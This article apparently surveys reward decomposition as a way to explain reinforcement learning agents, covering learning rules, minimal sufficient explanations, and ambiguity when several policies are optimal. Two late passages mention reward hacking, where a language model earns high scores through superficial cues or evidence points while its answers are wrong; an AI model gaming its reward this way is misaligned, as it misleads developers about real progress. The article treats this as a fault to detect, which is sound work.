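# Reward decomposition as an explanation of reinforcement learning agents, and its ambiguity when several policies are optimal

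## What a reinforcement learning agent computes, and what counts as explaining it

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward decomposition is a method for explaining the agent's choices by splitting the value of an action into parts, one for each kind of expected reward. For example, one part might be the expected reward for getting closer to a target, and another the expected penalty for collisions.

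A robot has to visit two places, in either order. It stands in a corridor one step west of a junction. One place is two steps north of the junction and the other is two steps south. The robot steps east, and an onlooker asks why it did that and what it will do next. The step east is easy to explain, because both places lie beyond the junction. But the onlooker can't work out from that explanation which way the robot will turn, because nothing in the task favours north over south.

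### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, covered in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, picks an *action*, and receives a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The robot's state must therefore include the places it has already visited as well as its position, because the right move at the junction depends on where it has been. The reward is 10 for the move that completes the second visit and 0 for every other move.

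Rewards that come later count for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 10 points that arrive on the sixth move from now are worth $10 \times 0.9^5$, or about 5.90. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may name one action or give probabilities for several. The *Q-value* of an action is then the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from there on:

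$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

A Q-value therefore depends on the policy the agent follows after the action, as well as on the action itself. If the robot steps north from the junction, continues to the northern place and then crosses to the southern one, the trip takes six moves and the step north has a Q-value of 5.90. If its policy is instead to head for the southern place first from wherever it is, it turns round after the step north. The trip then takes eight moves, and the same step has a Q-value of only 4.78.

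An *optimal policy* is one whose expected total reward no other policy exceeds, whatever the starting state. Every finite task of this kind has at least one. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the highest Q-value that any policy attains. These optimal values obey the Bellman optimality equation, which ties the value of an action to the best value available one step later:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1},a') \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

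One step north of the junction, with five moves left, the best available value is 6.56, so going north from the junction is again worth $0.9 \times 6.56 = 5.90$. The same calculation gives 5.90 for going south and 4.78 for going back west.

A task has only one set of optimal values but can have many optimal policies, as the textbook chapter points out. This is because the equation uses the largest value at the next step, regardless of which action attains it. When two or more actions share the highest value (a *tie*), the agent can take any of them, or choose among them at random with any probabilities, and still be optimal. The robot's task therefore has exactly one table of optimal Q-values and infinitely many optimal policies, some of which send it north first and some south.

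The chapter's teaching example, a grid of 25 cells, also contains ties. From the cell just below the top left corner, moving up and moving right both lead to a cell worth 22.0. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, treat it as well known that one objective can have several optimal policies. They add that such policies are typically different strategies, which visit different states or take different actions. Their paper studies policies that behave identically and differ only internally. The robot's optimal policies differ in behavior, and anyone standing in the northern arm of the corridor would notice the difference.

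### What a single total hides

The robot compares Q-values to pick its moves, and it went east because east had the highest one. In one sense this is a complete account of its choice, but *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) argues that Q-values usually give no insight into the factors behind a choice. In the paper's example, a car in a racing game may swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle and the penalty for crashing. Either consideration raises the Q-value of swerving, and the total does not show how much each contributed. In the video game Dota 2, the reward function for learning agents adds up more than ten types of reward, including net worth, kills, deaths and assists, but a standard agent receives only the sum.

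Adding rewards into a single total hides the reasons for an action's value. If the robot is also penalised for driving across wet floor, an action worth 5 might stand for 5 points of progress over dry floor, or for 12 points of progress less 7 points of expected penalty. The robot is right to treat the two alike, because its task is to maximise the total, but the difference matters to a person deciding whether to stop it. Juozapaitis and colleagues observe that rewards in many environments split naturally in this way, though the agent receives only the total. They propose giving the agent each term separately, so that it learns one value for each kind of reward, called a component value. The component values add up to the Q-value.

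### Explaining a step and explaining a strategy

Explaining why the robot steps east accounts for one action in one state, so researchers call it a *local*, or one-step, explanation. A *global* explanation covers the whole policy, which is to drive to the junction, visit the northern place, then turn round and visit the southern one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020), an early survey of the field, sorted methods by this distinction, and *TREX* (2026), a method for agents with several objectives, still uses it. Both also classify methods by timing. An *intrinsic* method builds an agent that people can understand by its construction, and a *post-hoc* method analyses an opaque agent after training.

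Most research is at one end or the other of the local–global scale. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled three surveys and counted 105 papers that explain single actions, 192 that explain policies, and only 11 that explain a particular run of events within one episode. They argue that neither of the two larger groups suits a person who wants to understand an agent's habit. One of their examples is a music recommender that works well except that it answers one request in ten with the same song. The song itself is fine, so only the repetition needs explaining. An explanation of a whole policy covers too much. For a warehouse robot that drives too fast toward people, it would also cover how the robot stacks boxes and scans barcodes.

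The onlooker in the corridor has a smaller version of this problem. "Why east?" is a local question about a single step. "What next?" covers more than that step but far less than the whole policy, and showing the onlooker the robot's next few moves would answer it.

Rachum and colleagues also draw on a finding from cognitive science and social psychology that good explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken, and the alternative determines which causes are worth citing. In the corridor, the reward for finishing the visits explains why the robot goes east rather than staying put. The optimal Q-values can't explain why it goes north rather than south, because they are equal for those two actions. Something outside the Q-values sends the robot north, perhaps the order in which its program lists the actions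 or a random draw.

### Giving reasons and enabling prediction

Writers on explainable AI have used "explanation", "interpretability" and "transparency" loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Puiutta and Veith tried to clarify these terms in their survey. They start from dictionary definitions, one of which says that to explain is to give a reason for something. They use *interpretability* for the more demanding ability to extract explanations and present them so that non-experts understand them and can ultimately "predict a model's behaviour". Stated more tightly than in their survey, an explanation gives reasons for an event, and its interpretability is the degree to which it lets a person predict the agent's behaviour.

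A true reason for an agent's action may not be enough to predict what it does next. The printout of the robot's Q-values gives a true reason for the step east. A trained reader can also use it to predict that the robot will not turn back west at the junction, but not whether it will turn north or south. Someone who has watched the robot turn north fifty times, however, can predict the fifty-first turn without knowing any reason for it.

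Another advantage of prediction is that researchers can measure it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe several tests for people who have seen an explanation. Participants may have to name the agent's next action, pick its overall goal from a list, or name its next sub-goal, which is what it is trying to do over the next few actions. The next-action test is easy to score, but agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, and a correct guess about one of them gives little information about the larger plan. Sub-goals are more informative over a long run, but the field has no agreed definition of a sub-goal, and Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for determining an agent's true one.

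In the corridor, the onlooker already knows that the overall goal is to visit both places, and would pass the test on that goal without any explanation. But the onlooker doesn't know whether the next sub-goal is north or south, and so doesn't know the next action either.

### Where reward decomposition stands

The most recent large survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), reviews more than 250 papers, selected through 2024. It sorts them by what they explain: a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Reward decomposition explains single actions. Of the works in that category, 54 identify the features of the current state that drove the choice, often with a heat map laid over an image. Another 31 justify the choice by its expected outcomes. Ten of these describe the outcomes in terms of reward, and eight of the ten use reward decomposition.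 It is hard to judge how well reward decomposition performs against other methods, because by Saulières's count only 55 of 238 papers in explainable reinforcement learning compare their explanations with those of another method.

Other surveys classify reward decomposition differently. Puiutta and Veith list it as global and post-hoc. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, put it among methods that explain an agent through its training and the components of its task, reasoning that it conveys the agent's objectives. The label "post-hoc" is hard to defend because, as Milani and colleagues describe the method, the designer splits the reward before the agent starts learning. The label "global" has some justification. The explanation concerns one action in one state, which makes it local by the usual definition, but every number in it sums rewards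 over the agent's whole future under some policy.

Saulières lists a proposal by Rietz and colleagues under two headings because it combines reward decomposition with a hierarchical agent, one that sets itself intermediate targets. The proposal is to show the agent's current target beside the explanation, and they tried it in 2022 on a simulated agent with two places to visit. They adopt Puiutta and Veith's definitions, so the test of the proposal is whether seeing the target helps a person predict the agent. Applying that test requires working out what the parts of a decomposed value explain about a choice, why ties between actions make those parts ambiguous, and whether showing the target removes the ambiguity.

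## Learning and reading a value for each kind of reward

Researchers kept separate values for separate rewards long before anyone used those values as explanations. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and its own learned Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. This is reward decomposition if each subagent stands for one kind of reward. Russell and Zimdars wanted a simple way to design complex agents, and in some tasks a subagent needed a much smaller description of the state than the whole agent would.

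Let $C$ be the set of reward components, and let the reward at each step be the sum $r = \sum_{c \in C} r_c$. The component value $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the Q-value calculated from the rewards of type $c$ alone. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove a slightly more general version in which each component has a fixed weight. The components must be combined linearly, but each one can be a nonlinear function of the state, such as a penalty that grows with the square of the robot's speed.

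The equation holds for any policy, as long as every term uses the same one. While an agent is learning, its policy is still changing, so a learning rule has to specify which future behaviour each component value describes, and existing rules do this differently.

### Three learning rules

The agent starts with rough estimates of its component values and corrects them after every step. Suppose it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r_c$ of each type and arrives in state $s'$. It then moves each estimate a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward a new target:

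$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of some next action $a'$. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three rules that differ only in the choice of $a'$.

Suppose the robot from the corridor reaches a spot with two ways forward. A short route over wet floor is worth 9 points of progress and −5 points of floor penalty, 4 in total. A longer dry route is worth 7 points of progress with no penalty, so the robot should take it. The table gives the value each rule would pass back from this spot, leaving out the discount. For the second rule, the robot explores the wet route one time in ten.

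| Rule | Next action used for each component | Progress | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for that component alone | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| drSARSA | The action the agent really takes, exploration included | 7.2 | −0.5 | 6.7 |
| drQ | The action with the highest summed value | 7 | 0 | 7 |

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the hybrid reward architecture (HRA) to make learning faster. Each component learns as if it alone controlled the agent. In the example, the progress component's value assumes the wet route and the floor component's value assumes the dry one. Together they add up to 9 points, which no route yields. Van Seijen and colleagues accepted that the sum generally differs from the optimal Q-values, because each component usually depends on only a few features of the state and is therefore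 easy to learn. An agent can also act well on wrong totals, as long as the best action still has the highest total. Their agent scored above human level in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

The ranking can be badly wrong, however. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows why with a small task. The agent can stay put, collect one reward or collect another, and collecting either one ends the task. Suppose the rewards are 10 and 8 and the discount factor is 0.9. The HRA rule values the two collecting actions at 10 and 8. It values staying put at $0.9 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 8 = 16.2$, because each component's value assumes that its own reward is collected next. So the agent stays put forever and earns nothing. This happens whenever the discount factor exceeds the larger reward's share of their total, here about 0.56. In general, the HRA rule sums the components'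 separate maxima, which is never smaller than the maximum of the summed values. The excess is largest where the components favour different actions, which is also where a person would most want an explanation.

The component values can add up to a true Q-value and still not describe the agent's own policy. In one of van Seijen and colleagues' tasks, where the agent collects fruit on a grid, their architecture did best when every component learned the value of moving at random. All components then share one policy, so their sum is a true Q-value, but for random movement rather than for the policy the agent follows.

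Russell and Zimdars recommended the rule called drSARSA, which is named after Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns from the action the agent takes next. They found that subagents learning this way lead to a globally optimal policy, while subagents that each run ordinary Q-learning, as HRA's components do, lead to a suboptimal one. Juozapaitis and colleagues object to drSARSA because its values include the consequences of the random actions a learning agent takes to explore. People usually switch this exploration off once training ends. In the example, the robot would then never touch the wet floor, yet its floor component would still show an expected penalty of half a point. Reducing exploration during training doesn't solve the problem, because explaining why the agent rejected an action requires an accurate value for that action, and the agent must try it to learn one.

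The third rule is drQ, decomposed reward Q-learning. It first finds the action with the highest summed value in the next state,

$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s',a'),$$

and then uses $a^{+}$ for every component. The agent can still explore, because the update uses $a^{+}$ whatever the agent does next. The component values therefore move toward the values of the *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest total. This is the policy that the agent follows after training, and drQ is the only one of the three rules that aims at it.

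Juozapaitis and colleagues took the rule from earlier work on teams of agents, and Laroche and colleagues had studied it in 2017 under another name. Adding up the drQ updates of all components gives

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

which is ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. Laroche and colleagues proved this for the case in which every component's learner sees the full state. The condition matters because the greedy action depends on all the components. A learner that sees only the floor can't anticipate a turn that the robot makes for the sake of progress.

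### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Since the total follows ordinary Q-learning, existing proofs already show that it converges to the optimal Q-values. They don't show that each component settles on the right value, because errors in two components could cancel in the sum. Juozapaitis and colleagues supply the missing result for agents that store their values in a table. Suppose the agent updates every pair of state and action infinitely often, and its learning rates satisfy $\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$. The first condition on the rates keeps the corrections large enough to overcome a bad start, and the second makes them shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. Then, with probability 1,

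$$Q_c^{t}(s,a) \to Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a) \quad \text{for all } c, s \text{ and } a,$$

where $Q_c^t$ is the estimate after $t$ updates and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

Convergence proofs for Q-learning usually rely on a *contraction*, meaning that each update, on average, brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so all of them end up at the same point. The drQ update is not a contraction early in learning, because a small change in the totals can switch the greedy action and make a component's target jump. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that it becomes one after a finite number of updates. Intuitively, once the totals are accurate enough to fix the greedy action in every state, each component is only estimating the value of one fixed policy. The theorem is stated for a single optimal policy $\pi^*$, which leaves open where the components converge when ties give a task several optimal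 policies.

Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, are more sceptical about what the individual components mean. They study a broader family of algorithms in which all components use the action with the highest total, and they prove convergence only for that total. They argue that a component's value is meaningful only as part of the sum, and cannot be read as the expected reward of that type, because no component solves a Bellman equation by itself. This is true while the agent is learning, because the other components keep changing the policy. But once the greedy policy has settled, each component satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for that policy, and its value is the expected reward of that type under the policy. A bar in an explanation can therefore be read as an expected reward only if the policy has settled.

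### Cliffworld, a test with known answers

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules on Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the exact component values. The agent moves north, south, east or west, and bumping into the edge has no effect. It loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and gains 10 for a gold bar, 1 for one treasure and 15 for the other. The penalty for meeting a monster is −2 in one of the paper's figure captions but −20 in its text. A cliff, a monster or a treasure ends the episode. The best policy goes around and along a range of cliffs to the larger treasure and avoids the monster.

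The discrepancy probably doesn't matter much. Juozapaitis and colleagues report results for a version of the grid without random movement, where an agent following the best policy never meets the monster, so the size of the penalty affects only the value of stepping straight into the monster's cell.

They trained a neural-network version of each rule, with a small linear network for every reward type. They played ten test games at each checkpoint and averaged the scores over five runs. To check the explanations, they took the agent's greedy policy at many points during training, calculated its exact component values, and measured the average deviation of the learned values from the exact ones. The deviation fell almost to zero for drQ and drSARSA, which both learned the best policy, but stayed large for HRA, whose agent failed.

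In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right, into the wall, until the episode ran out, and the component values showed why. All three rules gave similar predictions for treasure, but HRA also predicted extra gold for each of the three moves that did not end the episode. Its gold value assumed that the agent would walk back to the gold among the cliffs after hitting the wall, while its treasure value assumed that the agent would step up to the treasure. The agent can't do both on its next move. Stepping up at once would end the episode and give up the predicted gold. With the test's discount factor of 0.99, delaying a 15-point treasure by one move lowers its value by only 0.15 points, so even a small amount of predicted gold is enough to make hitting the wall score higher. This is the trap Laroche and colleagues described, in a task that was not designed to produce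 it.

Cliffworld is strong evidence against using HRA for explanations, but it gives little reason to prefer drQ to drSARSA. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that their experiments show drSARSA producing unintuitive explanations, yet in Cliffworld its component values were close to exact and looked much like drQ's. The case for drQ is theoretical. Unlike drSARSA's values, drQ's describe the policy without exploration. This difference matters more when random steps are more dangerous or more frequent.

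### From component values to reasons

A list of component values for one action still doesn't explain a choice, because a choice is between actions. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, therefore introduced the *reward difference explanation*, or RDX. For two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the same state, it lists the difference in each component:

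$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A difference is a reason for $a_1$ if it is positive and against it if it is negative. The differences add up to the gap between the two Q-values, and a bar chart can show them with one bar per component.

With many components, the chart becomes hard to read. The *minimal sufficient explanation*, or MSX, keeps only the bars needed to justify the preference. It starts from the total disadvantage of $a_1$, the sum of all the reasons against it:

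$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive part of the MSX is the smallest set of reasons that outweighs this disadvantage:

$$\text{MSX}^{+} = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

A program can find this set by adding positive reasons from the largest down until their sum exceeds $d$. Erwig and colleagues stopped there. Juozapaitis and colleagues added a negative part, which shows why the explanation needs every reason in $\text{MSX}^{+}$. They take the sum of the positive reasons kept and subtract the smallest of them. This gives the *just-insufficient advantage*:

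$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^{+}} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^{+}} \Delta_c$$

The negative part is then the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs $v$:

$$\text{MSX}^{-} = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

Suppose that on another day the robot prefers the wet route to the dry one, and its five differences are +6 for time, +3 for battery, +1 for noise, −1 for wear and −7 for wet floor. They sum to +2, so the wet route wins narrowly. The disadvantage $d$ is $1 + 7 = 8$. Time alone is not enough to exceed 8, but time and battery together make 9, so $\text{MSX}^{+}$ contains these two. Without battery, the smaller of the two, the advantage falls to $v = 6$. The wet floor's 7 exceeds that, so $\text{MSX}^{-}$ contains only the wet floor. The explanation, which omits noise and wear, is that the wet route saves enough time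 and battery to make up for the wet floor, and that the time saved would not have been enough alone.

If several sets are equally small, Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the one with the larger sum, then break any remaining ties alphabetically. They also state that both parts are empty when every reason favours $a_1$. Their formula doesn't quite produce this, because $d$ is then zero and the sum of an empty set, also zero, is not greater than $d$, so a program needs to treat this case separately.

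Erwig and colleagues tested the method on a grid where an agent collects fruit and random lightning can kill it. They used nine reward types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state, a single fruit was enough to justify moving right rather than left, because its difference of 0.14 outweighed all the disadvantages, about 0.12 in total. Justifying the move right rather than up took three fruits, worth 0.22 together against disadvantages of 0.20. Across all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, one reason was enough in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging, though a grid where almost every component is one piece of fruit may be an easy case.

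An MSX is short partly because it compares only two actions. The minimal sufficient explanations that Khan, Poupart and Black proposed in 2009 had to show that an action was better than every alternative. If an action beats one alternative on speed and another on safety, such an explanation has to include both reasons. An MSX avoids this, but the reader must choose which alternative to compare.

### Finding faults in a lunar lander

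Juozapaitis and colleagues also applied the method to Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent fires a spacecraft's main, left or right engine, or does nothing. A safe landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 100, and using fuel brings a small penalty. Small *shaping rewards* also guide the agent during learning. The researchers split these into four components, for the spacecraft's angle, whether its legs touch the ground, its distance from the landing pad and its speed.

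The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land safely and consistently. Surprisingly, near the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The rewards for the real objective hardly affected this decision or most others. MacGlashan and colleagues later found a similar pattern with a different learning algorithm. They measured a component's *influence*, meaning how much the agent's preferred action would shift if that component were missing. A component can have a large value but no influence if the agent will receive the same reward whatever it does. Averaged over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout.

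Neither result proves that the agents were wrong. Designers add shaping rewards to guide the agent long before it lands, and van Seijen and colleagues note that shaping of a certain mathematical form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Both of Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents did land. Developers can use the explanation to decide which rewards to check, because an agent that relies this heavily on a shaping reward will follow it even if it is badly designed.

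The HRA agent crashed, either by toppling over or by flying out of the frame. Its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine because doing nothing avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Crashing early, in effect, put an end to those penalties. HRA also wrongly predicted large positive values for components that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a neural network's weights, which can push an estimate slightly above zero early in training. The learning rule then uses that estimate as part of the target for other estimates, and the error grows. HRA is especially prone to this because each component uses its highest estimate in the next state, and so passes on estimates that are too high.

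MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder form of this error in their own agent, whose predicted crash penalty hovered around zero and was sometimes positive. They fixed it by forcing the prediction to stay negative, which didn't improve performance but made the values easier to interpret. They also noticed that the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, even though the reward was getting closer. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime. Adding a feature that measured how long the craft had been still markedly improved the predictions.

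In each of these cases, a developer can check a component because they know what it should look like. A penalty can't be positive, and the value of a reward should rise as the reward gets closer. This doesn't work for a single Q-value, since almost any total is plausible. The benefit is clearest for experts debugging an agent, and the evidence consists of examples chosen by the tools' inventors. Researchers have studied separately whether reward bars help ordinary users understand the agent better.

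### Who chooses the components

In all these experiments, a person decided what counted as a kind of reward. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that any reward function can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, and they recommend components that depend on few features of the state because these are easy to learn. Fatemi and Tavakoli split rewards by size, with one component for rewards up to 1, another for those up to 10 and a third for those up to 100, so that a neural network can handle each at a suitable scale. Both choices help learning, but a person would learn almost nothing about why an agent acted from a bar labelled "rewards between 1 and 10".

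Even sensible labels can change an explanation. Suppose the designer of the robot had combined time and wet floor into one component called "route". Its difference is $6 - 7 = -1$, and the other differences are still +3 for battery, +1 for noise and −1 for wear. The total is still +2, and the robot makes the same choice for the same expected rewards. But the total disadvantage is now only 2, so battery alone forms the positive part of the MSX. The explanation is now that the robot is saving its battery, with no mention of the wet floor. Both explanations are correct, but someone deciding whether to stop the robot needs the one that mentions the wet floor. When a component combines advantages and disadvantages, they cancel and the explanation doesn't show them, which is the problem that reward decomposition is meant to solve.

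Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, let a language model decide how to split the reward. Their system answers questions about a trained agent in ordinary language, using five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with different roles. One copy, the coder, receives the reward function's code and a description of the task. It rewrites the code to return each part of the reward separately and gives each part a short name. The system then runs the agent in a simulator and records the parts at each step. Because this method does not learn component values, it works on an already trained agent, but it requires a simulator.

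Kim and colleagues tested the system on four connected water tanks. The agent controls two pumps and has to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. Its reward is

$$r_t = -\left[100\,e_{1,t}^2 + 100\,e_{2,t}^2 + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert^2\right],$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors in the two water levels and $u$ is the pair of pump settings. The formula falls naturally into three parts, one for each tank and one for abrupt changes to the pumps. Asked what the agent was trying to achieve at a certain moment, the system answered that it was mainly correcting the second tank, and was accepting some extra pump activity in the short term to do so. Had the coder merged the two tanks into a single "water level" component, the part of the answer about the second tank would have disappeared.

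Most rewards are harder to split than this one, and the system has few safeguards against splitting them badly. An evaluator checks the coder's work, but its published instructions cover only whether a newly written policy matches the user's request and do not mention rewards. Kim and colleagues measured how reliably the system writes such policies, but give no comparable figure for splitting rewards. It would be easy to test automatically whether the parts add up to the original reward. It is harder to test whether they are the right parts, as the robot's "route" component shows by passing the addition test perfectly.

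Another option is to discover the components. *IR$^3$* (2026) does this for a reward model, a neural network that scores a language model's answers during training. The score is a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, so any way of splitting that activity into additive parts also splits the score. The method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the activity through a small number of active features, then lists how much each feature adds to the score. It is meant to expose *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score through superficial cues without giving better answers. A designer is unlikely to list such a cue as a component in advance. However, a person has to work out what each discovered feature means.

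No choice of components can show what in the situation made a value high or low. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that an explanation by sub-rewards may show that the agent expects a collision penalty, but it does not identify the obstacle. They extend reward decomposition with a method that finds the state features behind each component.

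### Uses in 2026

Surveys of explanation methods still routinely include reward decomposition. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), for example, recommends drQ, RDX and MSX to engineers who use reinforcement learning in wireless networks. Developers of language models also split rewards, though mostly to improve training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo and Sinha (2026) train language-model agents on tasks from crossing a frozen lake in a grid to writing long research reports. The usual method gives a whole attempt one score. They divide that score among a fixed list of subtasks so that training can reinforce the steps that mattered for each subtask.

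*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a case in which a separate figure for each kind of reward would help a developer. Its agent earns points for correct answers and for basing them on evidence, and loses points for cost and repetition. Each part is scored independently, so the agent can earn the points for evidence even when its answer is wrong. Because it is often easier to look like a good agent than to answer correctly, the total can rise while correctness falls, and a developer who sees only the total would mistake this for progress.

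Training methods for language models can also break the addition that reward decomposition depends on. Many of them compare a group of answers to the same question and rescale each answer's reward by the spread within the group. Rescaling each component separately and then adding gives a different result from rescaling the total. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) analyses this for models that handle both images and text, and finds that the difference is small when the components are nearly independent, the groups are large or there are few components. In other cases, bars made from the rescaled components would not add up to the signal that trained the model.

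*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) is the recent work closest to the original idea. It estimates the value of every action by all 22 players, using data from 95 matches in Japan's top league. The method predicts how much of each tactical feature will follow an action and multiplies each prediction by a weight set in advance, so an analyst can see which features make a run or a pass valuable. The learning rule resembles drSARSA because it uses the action that the player in the data took next, so the values describe how these footballers played rather than how they should play.

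Ide and colleagues suggest that analysts could change the weights afterwards to reflect different tactical preferences. This is easy because the predictions stay the same and only their weighted sum changes. But MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values describe a single policy, so changing the weights doesn't show what would happen once the policy had adapted to them. A coach who doubles one weight gets a new ranking of each player's possible next moves, but that ranking still assumes that everyone goes on to play as before.

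## Why several optimal policies make the explanation ambiguous

Component values describe one policy, but a task with ties has several optimal policies. These policies can have different component values, and the explanation doesn't show which policy its values describe.

Any two optimal policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, have the same Q-values:

$$\sum_{c \in C} Q_c^{\pi_1}(s,a) \;=\; Q^*(s,a) \;=\; \sum_{c \in C} Q_c^{\pi_2}(s,a)$$

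This equation fixes only the sum of the components. If the expected return from one kind of reward is 3 points higher under $\pi_1$ than under $\pi_2$, the expected return from the other kinds combined must be 3 points lower.

### Three roads with the same total

Suppose a delivery vehicle can choose action $a$, which leads to a fork with three roads, or action $b$, which leads to a long detour. All the roads end at the same depot. A navigation component penalises distance, and an obstacle component penalises driving close to a hazard. Rewards are not discounted.

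| Route | Navigation | Obstacle | Total | RDX of $a$ over $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then the near road | −4 | −3 | −7 | (+5, −3) |
| $a$, then the far left road | −7 | 0 | −7 | (+2, 0) |
| $a$, then the far right road | −7 | 0 | −7 | (+2, 0) |
| $b$ | −9 | 0 | −9 | |

The vehicle prefers $a$ by 2 points whichever road it takes afterwards, but the explanation depends on the road. If it then takes the near road, $a$ saves 5 points of distance, which outweighs 3 points of obstacle penalty. If it takes either far road, $a$ saves 2 points of distance and the obstacle doesn't affect the comparison.

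The vehicle may also choose its road at random. If it takes the near road with probability $p$, the component values of $a$ are $(-7+3p,\ -3p)$ and the RDX is $(2+3p,\ -3p)$. The difference in totals is still 2. With $p = 0.5$, the obstacle bar shows a penalty of 1.5 points, although the penalty on any single trip is either 3 points or 0.

*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes this averaging in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where each reward is a list of numbers, one per objective, and a utility function turns the list into a score. If the agent chooses at random between two tied options, the values it learns for the preceding action converge to a point on the line between the two options' values. When the utility is a weighted sum, all points on that line have the same utility, so the agent still chooses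 correctly.

With other utility functions, averaging can make the agent choose a worse option. In one of their tasks, two options yield (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1). The utility is twice the first number minus the product of the other two, which gives 9 for both options. Their average, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of 5, so an alternative worth 7 looks better and the agent wrongly chooses it. Reward decomposition uses a plain sum, so its agents never make this mistake, but for the same reason a developer can't detect the ambiguity from the agent's score.

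The same experiments show that even the rule for breaking ties between actions can affect which optimal policy an agent learns. Vamplew and colleagues compared random tie-breaking with two fixed rules, one that always took the lower-numbered of the tied actions and one that always took the higher-numbered. Both fixed rules led to far fewer wrong choices than random tie-breaking. When agents did find an optimal policy, those using one fixed rule tended to find a different policy from those using the other. Renumbering the actions would therefore have changed the component values the agent learned, even though the task stayed the same.

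### Different explanations, and different futures behind one explanation

The near road and the far roads show that equally good agents can have different explanations for the same action. A reader who knows the three roads and their penalties can still infer from an obstacle difference of −3 that the vehicle will take the near road, since no other road has an obstacle penalty. A reader without a map can't infer this, because for all they know every route that starts with $a$ passes the hazard.

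The problem is harder with the two far roads, which lead the vehicle through different places but have the same RDX, (+2, 0). Even a reader with a complete map and exact component values can't tell whether the vehicle will turn left or right, which the reader needs to know if a person is standing on the left road.

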